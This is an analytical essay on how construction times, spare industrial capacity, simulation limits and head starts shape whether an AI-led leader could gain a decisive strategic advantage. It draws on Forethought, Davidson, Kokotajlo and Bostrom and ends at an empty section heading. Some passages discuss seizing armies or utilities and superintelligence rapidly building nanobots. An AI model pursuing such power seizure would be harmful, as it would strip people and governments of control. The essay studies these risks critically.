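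In November 2024, Cerebras (2024), a company that makes chips the size of a dinner plate, announced that one of them had passed 1.1 million steps a second, 748 times the speed of what was then the world's top supercomputer. The trade site DevX puts it 20 percent ahead of Anton 3. The simulated atoms were in metals, which are simpler to calculate than proteins in water, and the company had yet to extend the method to biological molecules. The table assumes steps of two femtoseconds for the Cerebras chip:

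| Hardware | What it simulates | Simulated time per day | Wait for one millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 chip | A standard protein test | 0.86 microseconds | 3.2 years |
| Anton 3, full size | A million atoms | 100 microseconds | 10 days |
| One Cerebras chip | Metal atoms | 190 microseconds | 5 days |
| 12,000 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer | Atoms at near-quantum accuracy | 0.15 microseconds | 18 years |

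The first row uses a speed from NVIDIA's *HPC Application Performance*. The last row comes from *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2024). Their method is more accurate and can follow chemical reactions. In their abstract, they promise a millisecond of simulation within a week, but at 149 nanoseconds a day, a week gives only about a microsecond.

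Ordinary hardware is improving too. *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (October 2026) reports a typical speed of 109 million atom-steps a second on a single graphics card, using forces predicted by a model trained on more accurate calculations. For a million atoms, that is 109 steps a second. Even at two femtoseconds a step, the card would simulate only about 19 nanoseconds of motion a day.

A chemist who only wants to know whether a protein folds can find out much sooner by testing a real one. Simulation is useful because it shows where every atom goes, which no microscope can do. Simulating Kelly's ageing cells would take far longer. At the speed of the Cerebras chip, simulating 30 years atom by atom would take about 14 billion years, even if the chip could hold a whole cell.

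Researchers have ways around the small steps. They can treat groups of atoms as single grains, which lets them cover more than 100 times as much simulated time, according to *Multi-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2024), but they then have to work out new forces between the grains. They can also train a program to skip the steps. In 2025 a Microsoft team published BioEmu, which produces thousands of plausible shapes of a protein per hour on a single chip. It shows which shapes the protein takes, but not how long it takes to change from one to another. The team trained it on more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics simulation, along with measured structures and hundreds of thousands of measurements of protein stability.

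### Nuclear weapons without test explosions

Sandia Lab News (2024) reports that three American nuclear weapons laboratories worked on the Cerebras project. These laboratories have long needed simulation because the United States stopped exploding nuclear devices in September 1992 and maintained its warheads for decades without another test. Scientists take old warheads apart, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and use supercomputers to predict whether the weapons would still work.

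The laboratories had more than 1,000 earlier explosions to check their programs against, and have mostly stayed close to designs that worked. Simulation was less reliable when they tried something new. At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams squeeze a pellet of hydrogen to make it fuse. Simulations had suggested that the pellet would ignite by 2012, but the first shots fell well short, and the facility did not get more energy out of a pellet than the lasers put in until December 2022. Researchers spent much of those ten years finding out where the simulations were wrong.

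The simulations then became much more useful. Before the successful shot, a model that combined them with results from earlier shots predicted a 74 percent chance of ignition, the laboratory's scientists reported in 2025. This largely supports Kelly's remark about fusion, although human scientists took ten years, and a faster thinker might have learned more from each failed shot.

### Robots trained in simulation

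A walking or flying robot is much easier to simulate than a protein, because a program can treat the robot as a few dozen rigid parts and advance time in steps of about a thousandth of a second. In 2021 researchers simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot at once and taught it to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. The real robot could then walk using what it had learned in simulation.

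A simulated robot never matches the real one exactly, so engineers vary its weight, friction and motor strength at random during training. A program that copes with all the variations will probably cope with the real robot. In 2023 a Swiss team trained a racing drone for about 50 minutes on one computer and corrected the simulation with roughly 50 seconds of real flight. The drone won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. A Dutch team's drone, also trained in simulation, beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025.

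Touch is harder to simulate than flight. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand solved the cube 60 percent of the time, but only 20 percent when the cube was thoroughly scrambled.

### AlphaFold and predicted materials

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that if thought alone could predict the structure of proteins, molecular nanotechnology (machines built with atomic precision) would probably follow very soon. AlphaFold, a program from Google's DeepMind, came close to meeting that condition in 2020, when it predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

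AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 examples that laboratories had measured and shared since 1971, rather than by simulating folding step by step. Each structure could take months or years to measure. AlphaFold therefore depended on decades of experiments, though it needs no new ones for most new proteins. Molecular nanotechnology of the kind Yudkowsky described hasn't followed, but this doesn't refute him, since he was imagining a superintelligence that would use the predictions. Still, a designer of protein machines also has to know how the parts move, bind and fail in a crowded cell, and there are far fewer measurements of that.

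Much work can remain after software predicts a new material. In 2023 DeepMind published about 380,000 crystals that its software predicted would be stable. Other laboratories had already made 736 of them independently, or 0.2 percent. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so that figure isn't a success rate, and the A-Lab made most of the compounds it attempted. But predicting that a material is stable doesn't show how to make it or whether it is useful.

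In January 2025 Microsoft researchers published MatterGen, a program that designs materials to have a requested property. They asked for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and had one of the designs made. Its measured stiffness was 169 gigapascals, which is close enough for the design to be a useful first guess but not to replace the measurement. A chemist later argued that the compound was already known and had been in the program's training data.

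### Which unknowns need new measurements?

Thinking can work out what known laws imply, as long as the calculation is feasible. It can also choose between theories when existing data fit one better, as Mercury's orbit fit Einstein's theory of gravity better than Newton's. It can't supply a number that the theory leaves open, such as the cosmological constant, or determine the condition of a particular object that nobody has examined. If an effect is too small to show up in existing data, someone has to build a better instrument.

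People often don't know in advance which kind of unknown they face. Before the Hanford reactor started up, nobody had measured how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons. A better thinker might have seen that this number mattered and asked for it earlier, but someone would still have had to measure it.

Yudkowsky thinks that instruments limit particle physics and parts of astronomy, but not most research. His evidence is that most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, while physicists use every minute on an accelerator. If instruments were the main limit elsewhere, laboratories would run them around the clock. This is a good argument that instruments aren't the main limit, but a weaker argument that waiting isn't, because cells keep growing and samples keep ageing after the staff go home.

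A fast thinker can often choose a goal that doesn't require measurements nobody has made. The Manhattan Project dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having tested a complete one, because the design was simple and physicists had measured what they needed to know about its parts. They weren't confident enough to do that with the more complicated plutonium bomb, so they tested it first. Someone who needs only one weapon that works can choose the design that existing data cover, but someone who wants to stop people from ageing has to work with the human body, even where data are missing.

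## What can fast thinkers do with equipment that already exists?

Fast thinkers can also avoid the time it takes to build a factory by choosing goals that don't require a new one. The world already has many factories and people who know how to run them.

### AI-directed human labor

Forethought expects an industrial explosion to start with people doing the physical work while AI systems tell them how. Workers would wear sensors or carry phones so that an AI system could watch what they do and advise each of them in real time. It could use the same data to improve the whole factory, and could coordinate many crews on one complicated project. None of this requires better robots, and most workers already own a phone, so it could spread quickly unless workers or regulators resist.

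Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold in this way:

| Source of the gain | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | Two studies, giving 1.6× and 1.9× |
| Better-run firms | 3× | Three papers, giving 1.7× to 3.7× |
| More manual workers | 2× | A guess about people leaving desk jobs |
| All three | 12×, rounded to about 10× | Multiplication |

The first row comes from studies of how much output varies between people who do the same job. In one study of mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation was 20 percent of the average. Forethought assumes a bell curve and takes a worker three standard deviations above the average, about the best of 740 workers. That worker produces 1.6 times as much as the average worker. Forethought rounds this up to 2, partly because AI advice might take people beyond today's best.

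Some readers objected to the bell curve because there would be far more to gain if a few workers were many times better than the rest. Another reader replied that measured output roughly follows a bell curve in most jobs, and that the extreme differences appear in elite desk work. I think the bigger problem is that nobody knows why the best workers are better.

An AI system can tell a slow bricklayer what to do next, but it can't give him a stronger back or ten years of practice. If only half of the gap comes from knowledge that AI could pass on, the gain would be a factor of 1.3 to 1.45.

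For firms, Forethought uses two standard deviations instead of three, because AI can't quickly replace a firm's old equipment. Some of the remaining gap probably still reflects better machinery. Some of it also reflects better workers, since good firms hire and train them, so multiplying the first two rows counts that part twice. Elsewhere in the same note, when Forethought estimates how much AI management would speed up the growth of robot factories, it calls the full factor of six aggressive and uses a more cautious two to four.

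The third factor depends on how many people can switch to manual work. If 60 percent of a country's workers already do manual jobs, moving all the others into manual work raises the number of manual workers by only two-thirds. Worldwide, manual workers far outnumber desk workers, so there aren't enough desk workers to double that number.

Doubling the number of workers also doesn't double output if the machines stay the same. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026), workers received 52.9 percent of output as pay in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. With that share, the simplest standard model of production implies that doubling labor while keeping the plant fixed multiplies output by 2^0.529, or about 1.44. That is an average. A workshop that runs one shift a day could double its output by adding a second, while a refinery that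 already runs day and night would gain very little.

Multiplying the lowest figures for each factor gives 1.6 × 1.7 × 1.44, or about 4. The highest figures give 1.9 × 3.7 × 2, or about 14. Correcting for double counting would lower both results, so a tenfold gain looks optimistic. But even a fourfold gain would equal two doublings of an automated industry, without the wait for new robots. This gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

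### What field experiments have found

Measured gains from AI assistance are much smaller so far, and most of the evidence comes from desk work. *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, describes an experiment in which access to an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-service agents by 15 percent.

 

Less experienced agents gained up to 30 percent because the assistant helped them work more like the best ones. The most skilled agents gained almost nothing. This is the pattern Forethought expects, on a smaller scale. But *AI and jobs* (2025) also covers a telemarketing experiment with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers, in which AI widened the gap between skilled and weaker agents. A chatbot filtered out uninterested customers and passed the rest to people. Skilled agents made good use of the time they saved, while weaker ones slowed down because only the harder cases reached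 them.

Research on physical work is at an earlier stage. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) notes that studies of AI assistance typically involve desk work. It cites one notable exception, a study of assistants that help factory workers fix problems on production lines. Equipment that could guide workers more closely already exists. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes software written for mixed-reality goggles, which add images to what the wearer sees.

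The tests have been small. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), 12 people each did the same task three times: unaided, with paper instructions and with an AI agent. The comparison with paper is useful because a good manual might provide much of the benefit. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026) reports 70 valid trials by eight volunteers, who assembled one product under a fixed camera in a laboratory. The volunteers sometimes repeated stages or ignored the prompts, and real workers may too, especially if the system often interrupts them by mistake. The researchers didn't measure how often it made that mistake.

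AI may help sooner by deciding where people should work than by guiding their manual work. *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (2026) describes a test by food inspectors in the Chinese city of Hangzhou in October 2024. They used two plans of 100 sample batches each, one drawn up by human experts and the other guided by AI predictions of risk. The experts' plan used 23 batches on one type of location, where no violations were found. The AI-guided plan largely avoided this waste, but people didn't make the best use of the predictions.

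None of these experiments tested a system much smarter than the people it advised, so they can't rule out a severalfold gain. But they give reasons to expect that people will limit how much of that gain a factory gets.

### Spare industrial capacity

American manufacturers ran at 76 percent of capacity in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Industrial Production Declines 0.4 Percent Amid Utilities Downturn* (2026). Running at 100 percent would raise output by just under a third. Returning to the 1988–89 peak of 85.5 percent, reported in the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), would raise it by about an eighth. Manufacturing capacity grew by only 1 percent in the year to September.

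FRED's *Capacity Utilization* defines capacity as the most a plant can keep producing on a realistic work schedule, with normal downtime and enough inputs. The utilization figures therefore don't compare output with what the machines could physically do, and a plant that adds a night shift could exceed 100 percent. For this reason, the government also asks manufacturers how much they could produce in a national emergency, and the Defense Department uses the answers to judge the country's readiness, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)*.

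Spare capacity is also uneven. *Can Tariffs Spur Higher Factory Floor Utilization?* (Braun, Decker and Kamal, 2025) compared each industry's activity in late 2024 with its peak over the previous ten years. Steel, clothing and household appliances had room to grow by around 10 percent of capacity or more, while food, petroleum products and basic chemicals had about 5 percent or less. If carmakers returned to their average utilization in the 1990s, they would make 1.7 million more vehicles a year without any new factories. Buyers of gas turbines or memory chips would still face the queues that the makers of those products report.

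Tariffs provided a partial test of how quickly spare capacity comes into use. By August 2025, American industries that gained more protection from imports had not raised their capacity utilization more than others. But Braun and colleagues found that these industries more often reported a lack of orders, which a large buyer would solve, and a shortage of workers, which people leaving desk jobs might ease.

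### Limits on a sudden large buyer

A firm with good designs and no factory can pay someone else to make its products. Nvidia pays TSMC to make its chips, and Apple also uses outside manufacturers for its phones. On a smaller scale, online services make circuit boards and metal parts from a customer's drawings, often within days. A fast thinker with money could use all of these manufacturers without hiring machinists.

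Laboratories can be rented too. Emerald Cloud Lab, an American company, runs experiments on its own instruments for customers who send instructions over the internet. In the earlier example of the ten-dial lock, a team spent six months building ten times as much laboratory space and finished in eight months in total. If it could rent that space from the first day, it would solve two dials a month and finish in five months. But renting works only for experiments that suit the available instruments, and customers still have to wait for reactions to finish and samples to arrive by post.

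A supplier can fit small orders into gaps in its schedule, but large orders use up its spare capacity. Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar (2022) found in *Convex Supply Curves* that after a jump in demand, industries with low utilization expand production twice as much as those close to full capacity. Near full capacity, more of the buyer's money goes into higher prices.

Even an idle factory takes time to deliver. Braun and colleagues cite estimates of the average time from gathering inputs to shipping the finished product, and the median across industries is 74 days. Economists derived those estimates from the size of firms' inventories, so a rush order could be much quicker. For complicated products, the supplier may also need new tools, and converting a car plant to make something else takes months.

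Suppliers can also refuse orders. Banks check where money comes from, export laws cover many kinds of equipment, and a manufacturer may wonder why an unknown customer wants 50,000 motors. A buyer could split the order among many firms, but would then have to assemble the parts somewhere.

### Abilities that need little new matter

Some kinds of power hardly depend on construction. Better software can spread to existing computers as fast as people, or the software itself, can install it. The customer-service assistant is a modest example, since a firm that has a working version can give it to thousands of agents who already have screens and headsets. Others need a great deal of material:

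| Ability | New material needed | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Little, if enough computers exist | Testing and installation |
| Persuasion | Little | People reading, talking and making up their minds |
| Finance | Little | Finding others willing to trade |
| Computer chips | Chip plants and their machines | Construction and production |
| Energy | Power plants, fuel and power lines | Equipment queues and construction |
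| Armies | Weapons, vehicles and supplies | Production, transport and training |

Running more copies of an AI program takes more chips, but a more efficient program can do more thinking on the chips that already exist. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. At one doubling a year, a fixed stock of chips could do four times as much thinking after two years. In the same note, Forethought estimates that the doubling time for robot technology is perhaps one to four years, which is one reason it expects industry to speed up later than software.

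Someone with the abilities in the first three rows can also use them to gain control of things in the last three. Building an army takes years, but an existing one can change sides in a day if its officers decide to obey someone else. Buying a power company takes far less time than building its power plants. These moves don't increase the world's supply of weapons or electricity, but someone who wants power over others may not need more of either. I think this is the weakest point in the argument that slow construction will protect people.

 

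Control gained this way can be fragile. Soldiers may refuse orders, a court can reverse a purchase, and stolen machines need fuel, spare parts and people willing to operate them. Until robots can do that work, whoever seizes existing equipment depends on many people continuing to cooperate. Persuasion and money can win some cooperation, but most people would have to keep supplying a project they might come to see as a threat.

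### Could tiny machines bypass factories?

The most radical proposal is to skip large factories almost entirely and use very small systems that copy themselves and then build other things. Smaller objects are generally faster to build. Halving a machine's length cuts its surface to a quarter and its volume to an eighth, so it has twice as much surface per unit of volume for taking in material. Living things follow the same pattern.

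Forethought puts tiny machines in the last of its three stages, after AI-directed workers and automated factories. Some of its readers think a superintelligence would go straight to the last stage, because tiny machines might be easier to develop than clumsy humanoid robots. One suspected it would need only a single laboratory and a few days to get there.

The main objection is that nobody has such machines, and developing them would probably take a long series of experiments, each depending on the last. Forethought says AI might develop the technology early, but expects some kinds of progress to come only after industry has grown, because the experiments need so much physical infrastructure.

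Small experiments favor the quicker route because they use little material and a laboratory can run many at once. But at a week per round, 20 successive rounds would take under five months and 200 almost four years. A guess of a few days depends on better reasoning replacing nearly all of the rounds, and no one has shown that it can for a technology this far from anything people have built.

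## Does waiting on construction shrink a leader's advantage?

Suppose two rivals each need 24 months to build the same kind of factory. The leader's AI finishes the plans today, and the rival's AI finishes its own three months later. The factories open in months 24 and 27, so the leader is still three months ahead. The lead would also be three months if construction took ten years.

If both sides have to wait equally long for construction, the leader's advantage comes later but lasts just as long. Suppose a factory takes two years to build and the leader starts three months before its rival. Between months 24 and 27, the leader has a working factory while the rival is still building. Many people expect the wait to shrink the lead because three months looks trivial next to two years.

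The gap between the two openings is the leader's head start plus any difference in construction time. If the rival could build in 21 months instead of 24, both factories would open in month 24. The wait changes the leader's advantage only if it is longer for one side or if one side uses it better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues similarly that, for the world as a whole, a fixed lag of a few years before AI research speeds up technology would delay a century of progress compressed into a decade, but not prevent it.

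### What is a head start worth?

Three months with one factory may not be worth much. If the leader and the rival follow the same growth path, with the leader *L* months ahead and industry doubling every *D* months, the leader's industry is larger by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

| Head start | Doubling every 24 months | Every 12 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.09 | 1.19 | 2 | 8 |
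| 6 months | 1.19 | 1.41 | 4 | 64 |
| 2 years | 2 | 4 | 256 | 17 million |

The last figure is absurd, since industry would run out of materials or energy first.

Slow construction does reduce the leader's advantage in one way, because it lengthens the doubling time. Suppose each unit of capital in the earlier equation for growth with building delays produces ten new units a year. If new capital could start work at once, a three-month head start would make the leader's industry 12 times as large as the rival's. If each unit took a year to build, the same head start would make it only 1.5 times as large.

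In Binder's example, a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year gives the leader four times the production. This assumes the economy has already reached its fastest growth rate. In his model of the transition from today's economy, electricity production takes about four years to double for the first time, so a two-year head start during that period gives the leader about 1.4 times as much electricity. Machinery doubles much sooner, so the leader's advantage in machine tools or weapons could be larger.

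A rival may also start with more industry. If its industrial base is four times the leader's, the leader needs a head start of two doublings to draw level, which is two years at a 12-month doubling time or six months at a three-month doubling time. Measured by value added, Chinese manufacturers currently produce somewhat less than twice as much as American ones. If those factories were equally useful for further growth, the United States would need a head start of most of a year at a 12-month doubling time.

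### How long have head starts lasted?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the dates at which the United States and the Soviet Union first achieved six technologies that both considered strategically important. He calls the gaps very approximate. The last column applies the formula above to them:

| Technology | Leader | Gap | Worth at a 12-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months | 17× |
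| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 months | 8× |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months | 1.3× |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month | 1.06× |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months | 1.3× |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 months | 32× |

Half of the gaps were four months or less, and the others were three to five years. Bostrom concludes that a few months to a few years is typical. Six races between the same two countries are a small sample, and most of these dates mark a first success rather than how many rockets or bombs each side could make. Bostrom thinks surveillance and globalization might shorten future gaps but not eliminate them, because one project will happen to have better staff or stumble on a better idea, and a rival that sees this may still need many months to change its approach.

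The fission bomb is the most useful case because the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, and its first bomb closely copied the American plutonium design. Even so, as Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, it took four more years to build one. The spies could steal drawings, but the country still had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants. Its first plutonium production reactor started up only in 1948.

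The United States didn't turn its four-year nuclear monopoly into world domination. It had only about nine bombs in 1946 and perhaps 170 by 1949, so for much of that time it could build bombs but didn't have many. Bostrom thinks it may still have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, favored threatening or launching a first strike. The government instead proposed international control of nuclear technology in 1946, and Stalin rejected the plan.

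### How a rival can catch up during the wait

If the rival in the opening example steals the leader's plans after one month, it can open its factory in month 25 instead of month 27. Theft alone can't put it ahead, but the rival can also learn from the leader's mistakes. If the leader has to tear out and rebuild part of its first factory, the rival can skip that work.

Starting early on general-purpose construction could help much more. Suppose preparing the site, connecting the power and putting up an empty building take 10 of the 24 months, and none of this work depends on the AI's plans. A rival that has already done it needs only 14 more months once its plans are ready in month 3. It finishes in month 17, seven months before a leader that started from nothing. xAI saved time in a similar way by putting Colossus in an existing factory building. But a building put up early may turn out to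 be the wrong size or in the wrong place. A careful leader would also build early, and if both do, the leader again finishes three months ahead.

A rival that can't catch up may instead try to stop the leader, for example by refusing to sell it parts or by attacking the construction site. A longer wait gives the rival more time to do so.

### How the gap can widen

The leader can use the wait to improve its plans. If it finds a way to finish in 20 months while the rival still needs 24, its lead grows from three months to seven. The rival's AI is thinking during the wait too, so the lead grows only if the leader finds improvements that the rival doesn't find or copy in time.

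Kokotajlo describes how secrecy could widen a lead even if the leader invents less than everyone else combined. Suppose the world publishes 100 inventions a year, the leading project keeps another 10 secret, and its nearest rival keeps 8. After five years the leader can use 550 inventions and the rival 540. Both can use everything public, so the gap comes only from the secret inventions and grows by two every year. If having more inventions also makes a project invent faster, the gap grows more quickly.

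Accelerating growth widens a lead as well. Bostrom compares this to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the distance between them grows once the leader starts downhill. In his example, an AI project takes nine months to get from human level to the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the self-improvement stage.

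The example is about software, which can improve without new factories. Industrial growth that keeps accelerating would have the same effect, but if construction times don't fall along with costs, growth accelerates less and the gap widens more slowly.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, asks whether a country could win a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative. He starts with a model in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If output starts at *Y*₀, then after *t* years it is

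*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Take two countries with outputs of 2 and 1, and let *k* be 0.1, so that they start by growing at 20 and 10 percent a year:

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

With exponential growth at equal rates, the ratio would stay at 2. Here the smaller country's share becomes negligible, though it never stops growing. The formula must break down before year 5, when it gives the larger country infinite output.

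This version assumes that countries don't trade. If they do, the size of the whole trading bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone else traded with each other, they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks a lead in AI could get the United States there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. He presumably means an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, since a quarter can't rise eightfold. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

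No country can make everything it needs. If the United States were cut off from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson replies that even if ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with over half of world output would keep its share and could still pull ahead. That country might also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms. But the claim that it would keep its share assumes equal damage on both sides, and a country that lost its only source of an essential machine could suffer far more than one that lost some customers.

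Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had developed. To prevent such copying, the leading country would have to stop its companies from selling their best products abroad, which would lose them a great deal of money. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI systems would be most valuable when directing, say, German workers in German factories. The first generation of advanced robots would then be in Germany as well as America, and would build the next generation there.

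Even a country that outgrew the rest might not stay ahead. It would eventually run into the limits of technology, and others would catch up unless it had used its lead to take resources they couldn't reach, such as most of the solar energy in space.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could overtake everyone else. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If a company acquired $1 trillion of it and kept its monopoly on advanced AI for another nine months, its capital would need to double every month, reaching $512 trillion, to overtake everyone else's. At the one-year doubling time Davidson expects at first, it would have only about $1.7 trillion. He considered this outcome unlikely but plausible, and later raised his estimate of its likelihood because AI that had already improved itself for some time might make industry double much faster.

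Davidson deliberately leaves war out of the analysis. That is a serious omission, because a country that expected to fall below 1 percent of world output would have a strong reason to fight before it got there.

### Would copying speed up too?

Kokotajlo gives copying much less weight. He argues that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 times faster, a 3-year lead would give as large an advantage as a 30-year lead did then. If it makes progress 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months would do the same. Leaks and spying would speed up much less, because they depend on people.

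Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home and failed. Kokotajlo responds in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that spies had a whole economy to steal from and decades to do it, while an AI company would need to keep its secrets for only months or a few years. This distinction is reasonable for software, but once the leader starts building factories, it needs suppliers, builders and customers, and its position becomes more like Britain's.

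His comparison with past wars also depends on factories speeding up. If an AI system does 50 years of weapons research in six months while industry doubles every year, its owner has 50 years' worth of designs but only 1.41 times as much production as an equal rival to build them with. A few far better weapons might still be enough, as the iron ships suggest, but the leader has to build and test them first.

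In the LessWrong comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with extra clues such as the finished product. He was imagining capable AI on both sides, while Kokotajlo was imagining a country with superintelligence facing people without it. Davidson then accepted that even a six-month gap could be enormous during a rapid improvement in software. He guessed it might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. German engineers using six-month-old AI might copy too slowly to matter.

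They still disagreed about how long the industrial phase would last. Davidson expects software progress to slow eventually, after which other countries would get AI about as good as the leader's. If industry still had many years of growth ahead, those countries could use the time to catch up. Kokotajlo agreed that this could happen if the two phases came one after the other, but he expects them to overlap. He thinks that by the time rivals had closed a six-month gap in AI, the leader could own more than half of the physical capital that matters for further growth. Davidson replied that nobody knows whether physical capital could double in under three months that early on.

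The estimates for present-day technology favor Davidson. If a country with a quarter of the world's industry doubled its industry every year, it would need about 19 months to reach half of the world total, even if industry elsewhere did not grow. Kokotajlo's case depends on much faster machines, and he thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that superintelligent systems could develop something like nanobots within three months by running experiments in many rented laboratories.

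Existing companies could also slow the leader. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the second-best AI company. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent rival could buy ASML, steal its data or hire away its staff and suppliers. Some of those methods are crimes, and building the machines would still take time.

### Why the leader in AI could lose the industrial race

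Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three ways in which AI could speed up its own development. They expect AI to automate them in this order:

| What AI improves | Main delay | Who would have most control |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new system, less for smaller improvements | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the United States |
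| Chip technology | Many months to change production and make enough new chips | Also chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | Also owners of mines, power plants and construction firms, including in China and the Gulf states |

They give software improvements alone about a 50 percent chance of making progress accelerate, and the three together about 90 percent, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. If software isn't enough, the leader may need many more chips before its AI becomes far smarter than people. In that case, it would depend on factories both to extend its lead in AI and to use it.

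That would favor countries that build quickly. Davidson and colleagues name China and Saudi Arabia as willing and able to expand industry fast, and suggest that authoritarian governments may also find it easier to keep consumption low and invest more. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, raises the possibility that such a country could win the industrial race even if it lost the race to advanced AI.

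Binder estimates that an economy doubles every 20 months if it reinvests half of its output, and about every 12 months if it reinvests everything. Suppose a country that reinvests half starts six months before an equally large rival that reinvests everything. The rival catches up 15 months after the first country starts, and by month 36 its industry is about 60 percent larger than the first country's. No real country could reinvest everything, so this example exaggerates the effect of investment.

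MacAskill and Moorhouse go further in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, writing that a country that waived permits and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry. But this could take a small country a long time. If it started with 5 percent of world industry and doubled that industry every 12 months, while the rest of the world doubled its own every 20 months, it would need more than ten years to reach half. Other countries would have time to relax their own rules or stop selling it machines.

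It is also unclear how much military power a larger economy would bring. The podcast's summary suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, presumably because economies have recently taken about that long to double. But a larger economy isn't necessarily more advanced. India's economy is several times the size of Switzerland's, yet India isn't decades ahead in technology. A country that won the industrial race with older AI might have more drones than the leader in AI, but worse ones.

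## Could a large physical buildup be hidden?

Other countries can react to a leader's factories only if they notice them. Their warning time is the time a buildup takes to produce usable power, minus the time they take to notice it. If a robot factory needs 24 months and a rival notices it after 6, the rival has 18 months' warning. If the factory needs only 7 months, like the fastest version of the small factory in the earlier example, the same rival has one month.

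### What a buildup gives off

Large projects leave traces long before they produce anything, and different people are in a position to see them:

| Sign | Who can see it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for turbines, machine tools or chips | Suppliers, and governments that license exports | Months or years before delivery |
| Permit applications | Local officials and often the public | Before construction |
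| Cleared ground and new buildings | Anyone who buys satellite pictures | From the first weeks of construction |
| Hiring | Competitors, universities and job seekers | Before and during construction |
| Freight | Ports, railways and customs officers | During construction and production |
| Power demand | Utilities and grid operators | From the application for a connection |
| Heat | Operators of thermal satellites | When the site starts running |
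| People who talk | Journalists, inspectors and spies | At any time |

Long queues give suppliers early notice of a buildup. A customer who reserves gas turbines in 2026 for delivery in 2031 alerts the manufacturer to a large power plant five years before the turbines arrive. The length of the queue is a weaker sign of a buildup. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report predicting that waits for Chinese-made generators and transformers will "lengthen mysteriously" if China diverts them to its own data centers. But ordinary demand had already lengthened the wait for transformers, so outsiders would struggle to tell a secret buildup from a normal shortage.

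Paperwork can provide more specific evidence of a buildup. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* analyzed thousands of procurement documents that China's military had published over three years and concluded that the military was acquiring advanced American chips.

People are often a better source of information than either. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls them the leakiest part of a security project, and notes that the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, including some Soviet spies. A fully automated industry would have few workers who could talk, but it would probably need human workers to get started. Denain and Rivière estimate that building plants to make ten million humanoid robots a year would take around 40,000 construction workers.

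### What satellites show

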